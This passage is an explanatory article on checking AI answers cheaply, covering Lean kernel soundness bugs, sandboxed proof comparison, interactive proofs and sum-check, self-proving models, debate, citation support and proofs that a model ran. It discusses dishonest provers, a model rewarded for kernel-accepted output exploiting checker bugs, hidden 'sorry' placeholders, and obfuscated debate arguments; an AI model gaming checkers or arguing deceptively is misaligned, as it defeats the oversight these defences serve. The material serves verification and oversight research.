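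Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of "False". Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 describe the repairs and which independent kernels had the same weakness. The comparison with the Collatz fault shows how unevenly a second kernel protects:

| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a datatype definition escaped checking (the Collatz case) | Current version catches it; the older one had a separate bug | Had the same fault |
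| Stored comparisons made an answer depend on the order of earlier questions | Catches it | Not stated |
| An unclear case got the answer "no" instead of an error | Accepted the false proof | Developers believe it lacks the fault |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow | Not affected | Written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime |

Nanoda would have stopped three of these false proofs and Lean4Lean probably stops the remaining one, but neither is enough alone.

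Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 emphasize that all three of Selsam's routes need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for a team that compiles its own work. This is reassuring about Mathlib, which people wrote to do mathematics, but less so about a model whose training rewards it whenever the kernel accepts its output.

The developers also reduced the chance of similar faults. The kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new datatype, which it used to add without checking them again. By default, it also does not compute numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. Lean requires a newer version of GMP, the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce false results.

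Proof assistants other than Lean have had such faults too. People have used an AI model to find bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq), and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

### What each defence covers

The axiom report from the command "#print axioms" shows whether a proof contains "sorry", assumes its conclusion or relies on compiled code. In 2025, three proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper relied on a bug in a search tactic. When the search failed, the tactic could close the goal with a hidden "sorry" and give no warning. An axiom report would probably have exposed this. Niels Voss recalls the case in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) began. One of the three proofs was for miniF2F, but Yang and colleagues found no "sorry" in DeepSeek's proofs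 for that set, so the two audits may have examined different files.

An axiom report can be wrong if it comes from inside the file being checked. Voss also recalls that in 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a Lean program that produced a proof of "False", and its axiom report showed nothing wrong.

Comparator addresses this by having the user state the theorem in a challenge file, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the prover submit a separate solution file. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the results. It then checks that the theorem and every definition in its statement are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the exported proof. A prover therefore can't pass the check by changing the theorem, redefining one of its terms or interfering with Lean's front end.

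Comparator still relies on the user's challenge file. If that file contains the sorting specification from earlier, Comparator will approve the method that returns an empty list. The user must also not have compiled the solution before running Comparator, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Some challenges also leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver supplies a statement P and proves that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The intended P is "True" or "False", but a solver can pass by choosing the Riemann hypothesis itself as P. A person, or some other judge, has to look at what the solver filled in.

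Comparator also assumes that the kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of Lean's kernel and nanoda needs to be correct. In the Collatz case neither was, but the second kernel still made it harder to get a false proof accepted, because a single bug was no longer enough. According to Lean's slides from a June 2026 talk, using several kernels also helps developers find bugs, because when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. These benefits depend on how independent the kernels are. Lean4Lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had carried over the relevant code from the official kernel.

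Old certificates remain useful after such repairs. OpenAI published its ten Lean proofs on 1 August, before most of the fixes, but anyone can run the same files through a corrected kernel.

A verified kernel comes with a proof that its code follows the rules of its logic. If the proof covers the whole program, it rules out missing checks like those in the table. Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has a proof that extends to the machine code. Lean has no comparable kernel in everyday use. Mario Carneiro is developing Lean4Lean partly to provide one, and in May 2025 he found a soundness bug in the official kernel through this work. The Collatz fault in Lean4Lean shows that its proofs did not yet cover that part of the code in July 2026. Even a finished proof would have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent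 system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Users would also still have to trust the hardware.

None of these defences can check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Someone has to read the statement and every unfamiliar definition it uses. This took Buzzard only minutes for the Grothendieck counterexample, but it takes much longer when a project uses its own definitions. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material not yet in Mathlib, according to Joseph Myers in the discussion Rute began.

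People may miss an error in a definition if they only read it, so Myers wants them to prove basic facts about new definitions before relying on them. For a definition of sorting, one might prove that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. One can also try to satisfy the specification with an obviously wrong program, such as one that returns an empty list.

Timothy Chow, another participant, thinks famous conjectures are the easier case. Many people can examine one formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and then use it for every claimed proof. A lemma in a new preprint has no agreed formal version, and an ordinary referee may not know enough Lean to tell whether the formal lemma matches the printed one.

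AI models can help with this reading, but so far they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs of problems and Lean translations and asked it to look for six kinds of error. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to separate the real errors from the false alarms. Newer models may be more selective, but a model that reviews its own translation may misread the problem in the same way both times.

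## What can a checker learn by questioning the prover?

The prover finished the equations, colourings and Lean proofs described so far before the checker began to read them. In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions chosen at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar one the same year.

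Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, use two graphs to illustrate how questioning helps a checker. A prover claims the graphs differ in shape, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every true claim of this kind. But the checker can secretly pick one of the graphs, shuffle the names of its points, and ask the prover which graph it was. If the shapes differ, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If the shapes are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which graph was picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

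A checker is now sound if it accepts a false claim with at most some small probability, however clever or dishonest the prover is. This limit can hold for every prover because the probability comes from the checker's own random choices. The checker is complete if an honest prover can convince it of every true claim.

### Checking a sum at one random point

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a checker confirm a sum that has too many terms to add up. For example, if g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. The prover and the checker work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

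1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). An honest prover sends 4x.
2. The checker tests that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 0 + 4 = 4. It then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 4x is 20 there, the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 5 + 10y.
4. The checker tests that 5 + 15 = 20 and picks a random y, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 75.
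5. The checker works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 · 5 · 7 = 75 for itself, and accepts.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 6. It must send a straight line, because the checker rejects anything else. It can't send the true line, 4x, because 0 + 4 is not 6. It might send 6x, which passes the first test. But two different lines agree in at most one point modulo 101, and 6x agrees with 4x only at x = 0. If the checker picks x = 5, the prover must then support a value of 30 when the true value is 20. It needs another false line, say 5 + 20y, which agrees with the true line, 5 + 10y, only at y = 0. If the checker picks y = 7, the false line gives 145, or 44 modulo 101. The checker's own calculation gives 75, so it rejects. The prover avoids detection only if the checker picks the point of agreement in one of the two rounds. The chance of that is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about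 2%.

The order of the messages matters, because a liar who knew beforehand that x would be 5 could send 46 + 15x. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 5 is the correct 20. The liar could then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation and get the false sum accepted.

For n variables, each raised to at most the power d, the same argument shows that a liar succeeds with probability at most nd/p, where p is the prime. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger proved the protocol sound and complete in Isabelle (*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, 2024). They wanted a machine-checked proof because published designs and analyses of related protocols had contained serious errors. For instance, the cryptocurrency Zcash had relied on a proof system that was insecure because its public setup data included extra information.

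The protocol saves no work with two variables. But with 100 variables, the checker reads only 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once, instead of adding up 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

This provides the missing way to check a "no solution" answer in SAT. As in the new 3-SAT algorithms, the prover and checker turn the formula into a polynomial whose sum over all assignments counts the solutions. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. If the prime is larger than 2ⁿ, a sum of 0 means that the formula has no solutions. A fast checker can therefore be confident that a formula is unsatisfiable even if every resolution proof is too long to store. This doesn't make NP equal to coNP, because a record of the conversation is not a certificate. A later reader can't tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance.

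In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The class IP contains the problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker, and Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE.

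### Provers that can do the work

The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power. An honest prover for SAT may have to add up 2ⁿ terms, which no AI model can do for large n. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, an honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The proof must still be sound against dishonest provers with unlimited power.

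Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum constructed such proofs for computations that fit into a small number of layers, where all the operations in a layer run in parallel. The prover makes a claim about the last layer. A sum-check reduces it to a claim about the layer before, and this repeats until the claim is about the input, which the checker has and can use to test the claim directly. The checker's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, and hardly at all on the number of operations in each layer.

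Czerner and colleagues' iSMC shows that interactive proofs can work in practice. It is a model checker, a program that determines whether a system such as a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. It sends its checker a list of the operations it carried out, and the checker tests the list by requesting the values of polynomials at random points, without repeating the operations. In experiments where the prover had up to 15 minutes, the checker took at most 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. Solving was slower, with iSMC taking on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker.

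### Models that prove their own answers

A trained model will sometimes give a wrong answer and sometimes fail to prove a right one, so it can't meet the definition of an honest prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires less of the model than of the checker.

The definition of a self-proving model assumes a fixed checker and a probability distribution over inputs. The checker must be sound on every input, meaning that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above some small number s. The model only has to do well on average. Its verifiability is the probability that, on an input drawn from the distribution, it gives an answer and then gets the checker to accept it. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. Such a model also answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because the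 probability that it gives a wrong answer and the checker accepts it is at most s.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train one. In the first, transcript learning, the model learns to write the prover's side of conversations that the checker has accepted. The honest prover in these conversations is usually an ordinary program. Training raises the probability that the model reproduces a recorded conversation exactly. This probability is a lower limit on the model's verifiability, since the checker may also accept other conversations, just as it would accept more than one pair of coefficients in the first section's example. Amit and colleagues prove that the method works if the probability is a concave function of the model's parameters and a few other conditions hold. Their bound on the number of transcripts grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages. The theorem doesn't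 apply to neural networks, which don't meet the concavity condition, but it suggests that short certificates are easier to learn.

If no efficient honest prover exists, one can sometimes produce the transcripts by working backwards. For example, knowing the factors of p − 1 makes it easier to certify that p is prime, but those factors are hard to find when p is large. A program can instead choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

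The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no transcripts. The model answers a random input and responds to the checker's questions. If the checker accepts, training makes everything the model wrote more likely; otherwise nothing changes. On average these updates raise verifiability itself, but a model whose proofs never pass can't learn anything, so training has to start with one that sometimes succeeds. Amit and colleagues regard the now common "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as an implementation of their method. In much of that work, however, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored correct answer, and the user gets no certificate.

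They tested both methods on greatest common divisors, with the checker from the first section. A small model with 6.3 million parameters received pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and had to produce the divisor and two coefficients. The table gives its results on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
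| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts that include steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on plain transcripts was usually right but often couldn't prove it. A user who accepts only proved answers has to discard almost 40% of its answers, and about 97% of those are correct. With the model in the last row, the user discards only 4%, and about a third of those are wrong, so a missing proof is a much more useful sign of an error.

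Reinforcement learning took four million rounds of training, or 34 days on one graphics processor, starting from a model that proved fewer than half its answers (the paper gives both 40% and 48%). The runs with steps of Euclid's algorithm took about 75 minutes each. Those models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they did more than copy out the algorithm.

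The gcd certificate is a single message and the checker asks no questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn to answer random challenges. Each model also learned only one task with one checker. Amit and colleagues leave open how to train a general model that can satisfy many checkers.

### When the answer depends on human judgment

All these protocols need an exact description of the computation. Many tasks for AI models depend on things that have no exact description, like a lawyer's opinion of a contract or the contents of a large database. Theorists model these as oracles, black boxes that answer questions but can't be examined.

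Sum-check doesn't help a checker verify a model's claim that exactly 3 of a contract's 1,024 clauses need rewriting if a lawyer has to judge each clause. The number of bad clauses is a sum with one term per clause, 1 for a bad clause and 0 for a good one, and the variables are the ten binary digits that number the clauses. At the end of the protocol, the checker must evaluate the polynomial with random numbers such as 5, 7 and 88 in place of the digits. For x + 2xy it could do this from the formula, but the lawyer has no formula, and no clause has those digits, so there is nothing for the lawyer to judge. The checker could construct a suitable polynomial from the lawyer's opinions on all 1,024 clauses, but then it could count the bad clauses itself, without a prover.

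A theorem relativizes if it stays true when both sides can consult any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, but the corresponding result for debate does. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. With perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

In the contract example, model A says that 3 clauses are bad, and model B disagrees. A must then state how many bad clauses are in each half, say 1 and 2, and B must point to a half where A's number is wrong. They repeat this with the half B chose. After ten rounds, one clause remains, and the lawyer reads it to settle the dispute. Without B, the checker would have to guess which half to pursue each time. If A was wrong about only one clause, the checker would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

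Experiments with real judges give debate some support. In three studies cited in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), judges were less accurate when they questioned a single model that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time than when two models argued for opposing answers.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if the honest model can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In the contract example, B can find it by reading the clauses. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false.

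For example, let N be the product of two huge primes, and suppose a dishonest debater claims that N is itself prime. It divides the possible factors up to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Fast tests show that N is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But finding out which one could be as hard as factoring N. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument. (A judge could run the fast test too, so this case would fool nobody. The danger is in claims for which the judge has no such test.)

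*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different game for this problem. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each part is true, without finding the false one. In the example, it could give 99.9% for every range. The prover then chooses which part to pursue, and gains if the estimator's probability for that part was badly wrong. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't exploit these estimates.

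This works only if the honest side's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the main claim. The argument about N fails this condition because lowering the probability of each part from 100% to 99.9% can change the answer from prime to composite. Honest provers must therefore find arguments that don't depend on every one of a thousand steps being right.

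Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game. The claims were answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both roles began as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in others. Stronger models judged the smallest claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimize the squared difference between its probabilities and those judgments, and they trained the prover by reinforcement learning.

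Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. That warning is reasonable, but the experiment can't establish their further claim that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The models were tiny by current standards, the debates were short and the rewards were noisy. Since the prover barely changed, the results don't show what a capable one would have learned. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they say that the results don't refute the theory.

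### Going back to one prover

Debate also assumes that the two models are equally able and that one is truthful. Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi wanted to do without these assumptions, but Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had proved in 2025 that a single prover can't handle every task with an oracle. For example, if the question is whether the number of bad clauses is odd, one wrong opinion changes the answer, so a checker facing a single prover must verify every opinion. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi identify two kinds of task where the checker can do better.

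The first kind is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a model has reviewed 10,000 clauses, and the result would survive errors in 1% of the opinions. The simplest of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole review, lists every question to the lawyer with its answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without being unable to match the fingerprint.
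2. The prover shows, with a short cryptographic proof, that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the review gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, here 200, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the lawyer.

If more than 1% of the answers on the list are wrong, the chance that all 200 samples miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If at most 1% are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. Three independent runs use 600 opinions and reduce the 13% chance to about 0.2%. The number of opinions depends only on ε, so a million clauses would need no more opinions than 10,000 clauses.

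This protocol is an interactive argument, which is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography in polynomial time. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. This version needs more questions when later questions to the lawyer depend on earlier answers.

Robustness is a strong condition. A few wrong opinions barely change an estimate that about 5% of the clauses are bad, but a single one can change the answer to whether any clause is bad, which is what a client usually wants to know. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. That protects against a careless lawyer, but it doesn't help much when one bad clause matters. With three opinions on each of 10,000 clauses, two wrong opinions out of 30,000 can still flip the majority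 on a bad clause, and a small random sample will almost certainly miss them.

In the other kind of task, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and the checker may query it at any point. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions to the oracle and another that encodes the answers. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those questions and answers. The checker picks a random point, asks for the values of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once to test whether it maps the first value to the second. If any answer is wrong, the oracle's reply matches the second value at only a tiny fraction of points, as in sum-check.

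Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the checker trusts must first process the entire database. A lawyer can't answer queries at such points.

Chen, Kalai and Xi ran no experiments, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Their checker also needs a description of the computation, even if it lacks the resources to run it. In the contract example, someone must already have written down which questions to ask the lawyer and how to combine the answers. The protocols don't yet cover tasks that people don't know how to break down in this way.

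### Checkers who make mistakes

In these protocols the lawyer's opinion is correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues study what happens when a person does the checking and may get it wrong. Their analysis uses two numbers for each check. If the person does the check correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most q. The person does it correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

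1 − c(1 − q).

The review's score starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. But every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. In one of their examples, q is 20% and c starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each check. To keep false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%, a review can have from 2 to 11 checks.

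The main illustration is a conference schedule. An organizer tests a model's claim that the schedule has no conflicts by checking requirements drawn at random from a complete list. This is a poor use of random checks. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, an organizer who makes no mistakes needs 299 passed checks to bring the risk of false acceptance below 5%, while going through the whole list takes only 100 checks.

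Random checks do much better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. Freivalds' test, for example, checks whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C fails at least half the time.

Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. They assume a person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time, so a false claim could pass up to 6.2% of the time, which is above their 5% limit. Their assumptions imply a success rate of about 99.1% for each small test. Together, the five tests let a false claim through at most 3.3% of the time and accept a true one at least 91% of the time, which meets both targets.

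The comparison depends entirely on these assumed rates. If the full multiplication were half as demanding in their model, it would meet both targets too. Their simulations used language models in both roles, so they provide no evidence about people. The value of c must also hold whatever the prover writes, including a reply worded to make a mismatch easy to overlook. Smaller steps may not guarantee that. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

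## In which domains can an answer come with a cheap check?

People make mistakes when they check an answer, so it helps to know which questions a small program can check for them. An answer can come with a cheap check if four conditions hold:

1. Someone can state the question exactly.
2. A true answer has a short certificate.
3. Checking the certificate costs far less than finding the answer.
4. The model can produce the certificate.

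Each condition can fail on its own. Factoring a large number meets the first three. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, so a model couldn't provide them as a certificate. Computing a greatest common divisor fails the third condition because Euclid's algorithm takes little longer than the check. A certificate still helps a user trust the answer, but it saves little work.

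| Domain | Exact question? | Short certificate? | Check far cheaper than search? | Can a model produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisors | Yes | Yes, two coefficients | No | Yes, for 96% of pairs after training |
| Linear optimization | Yes, given the figures | Yes, one multiplier per constraint | Yes | Yes, by calling a solver |
| SAT, "a solution exists" | Yes | Yes (978 bytes for the colouring of 7,824 numbers) | Yes | Yes, by calling a solver |
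| SAT, "no solution exists" | Yes | Not always (200 terabytes for 7,825) | Sometimes | Yes, by calling a solver |
| Software | Safety yes, correctness only with a specification | Usually (three times the code's size for packet filters) | Yes (5 to 10 seconds to find, about 1 to 2 milliseconds to check) | Often for textbook programs, less so for large projects |
| Mathematics | Yes, if the translation is faithful | Often, though some run to a million lines | Yes (7 milliseconds per Mathlib theorem) | Yes, for a growing share of research results |
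| A quotation appears in a source | Yes, given a matching rule | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A quotation supports a claim | Roughly | Sometimes | Yes, but the judge can be wrong | Often not |
| A given model produced an output | Yes | Yes | Quick to check, but very slow to prove | Yes, with separate software |
| Forecasts | Yes, if well worded | Not before the event | Only after a wait | No |
| Scientific findings | Partly | For the analysis, not the measurements | Not if it means repeating the experiment | In part |
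| Advice | Seldom | No | No | No |
| Physical actions | Only within a model of the world | Only within that model | Often, within that model | In narrow cases |

### Proving that no plan is better

Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each unit of one product and 2 on each unit of another. It makes x units of the first and y of the second, and wants 3x + 2y to be as large as possible. Labour, material and demand set these limits:

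- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 3
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

A model recommends the plan x = 3, y = 1, which earns 11. Substituting these values shows that the plan respects every limit. It doesn't show that the plan is the best, and there are infinitely many others to compare it with.

The missing part of the certificate is a list of multipliers, here 2, 0 and 1 for the first three limits. Twice the first limit is 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the third, x ≤ 3, gives

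3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every allowed plan must satisfy this, so none can earn more than 11.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a linear program because its goal and limits are sums of multiples of the variables. Finding the multipliers that prove the lowest ceiling is a second linear program, called the dual. With multipliers u, v and w, the dual minimizes 4u + 6v + 3w, subject to u + v + w ≥ 3 and u + 3v ≥ 2, with no multiplier below zero. The two conditions ensure that the combined limit contains at least 3x and at least 2y. The duality theorem, from the late 1940s, states that if a linear program has a best value, its dual has the same one, so a true answer always has a certificate. A model that claims the best value is 10 can't produce multipliers that prove it, because the plan (3, 1) earns 11.

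The check uses each figure in the problem only a few times, so it is quick even for problems with millions of variables. It also works when the multipliers are rounded. With multipliers of 2.01, 0 and 1, the same addition proves a ceiling of 11.04.

Linear programs even have short certificates for "no solution". If the workshop also promised at least 3 units of the first product and 2 of the second, adding the promises would give x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts x + y ≤ 4. By Farkas's lemma, every impossible set of linear limits can be combined into such a contradiction. If the variables must be whole numbers, short certificates are no longer guaranteed, and proofs can become as long as those for SAT. In either case, checking the certificate doesn't test whether the figures are right. If customers will buy only 2 units of the first product, a plan to make more would be wrong but could still pass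 the check.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. A polynomial map moves each point to a new one, using formulas built from addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If this is never zero, points that are close enough together go to different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse. A map with such an inverse never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

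On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post. The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates, where w stands for 1 + xy:

- w³z + y²w(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

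The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, w is −1/2, so the first coordinate of its image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the third coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The remaining step is to work out nine derivatives and confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which computer algebra does almost instantly.

Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a blind search would almost certainly have missed the counterexample. Its three formulas have degree up to seven, so the Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

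Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample, a polynomial map, in the proof assistant Isabelle the day after its announcement. They also extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open.

People could accept the counterexample without understanding where the map came from. Tao explained that later. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. The map is multiplication of such factors, written in a different form, so it sends three points to the same point. The check was quick because the conjecture was false. If it had been true, there would have been no such points to show, and a proof might have filled hundreds of pages.

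### Quotations as evidence

Many questions people ask a model are about facts in documents, and the natural certificate for an answer to one of these is a quotation. A program can quickly confirm that the quoted words are in the source, but whether they support the claim depends on what they mean.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to answer each question with a claim and a quotation from a web page. As the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only exact passages from the source. Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. A second model learned to predict the raters' preferences and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

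On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support with a quotation, since hardly any web pages mention that the drink doesn't give people wings. An accurate quotation can also be one-sided. A model might cite the one study that found an effect and leave out several that failed to replicate it, and checking the quoted page would not reveal the omission.

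Even a test for exact quotation needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *TenetBench* (2026), a judge model compares models' answers with Russian professional codes of ethics and must quote the words that break a rule. A search for the exact text found 62.3% of 1,343 quotations. Ignoring formatting symbols and accepting shortened or rearranged quotations raised this to 93.7%.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system in which code drops any quotation that isn't one unbroken stretch of the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. The code also drops quotations under two words or eight characters, because they could match almost anywhere. A model then classifies the remaining quotations as showing that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither. No model can override the code, but the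 code can't check whether this classification is correct.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often quotations pass each test. They asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines and to give an exact quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The highest rate of full support was 78.3%, from GPT-5 mini. When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, it usually lacked one of the claim's details. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy and quoted a sentence that gave the dose but not the week.

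Opus 5 had often read supporting evidence that it failed to provide. When a model searched the guideline sections Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Similarly, the small model usually gave the correct greatest common divisor but often failed to write valid coefficients. A model also judged whether the claims were supported, although it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. A well-supported claim may still be bad medical advice if the guideline is out of date.

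Results on the open web are similar. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports with links written by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on this last measure fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. These scores may be too low, because the software assumed that a citation covered all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, and some citations may have been meant to cover less.

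Such checks have become cheap to run. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small models such as MiniCheck match large ones at judging whether a source supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost. Both small and large models can misread a sentence, so the check can still be wrong.

### Proof that a particular model ran

A company that sells access to an expensive model could secretly run a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs of execution can expose this. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced that answer from the given input. Some of these systems apply the sum-check protocol to the layers of the network, and a zero-knowledge version does so without revealing the parameters.

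The customer can check the proof quickly, but making it takes far longer than running the model. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proofs of less than 200 kilobytes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each took up to 15 minutes to produce.

Like any record of a computation, such a proof shows that the answer is right only if someone has already proved the program correct. A customer could accept a verified SAT solver's output with such a proof, but nobody has proved a language model correct in a comparable way.

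### Forecasts, findings and advice

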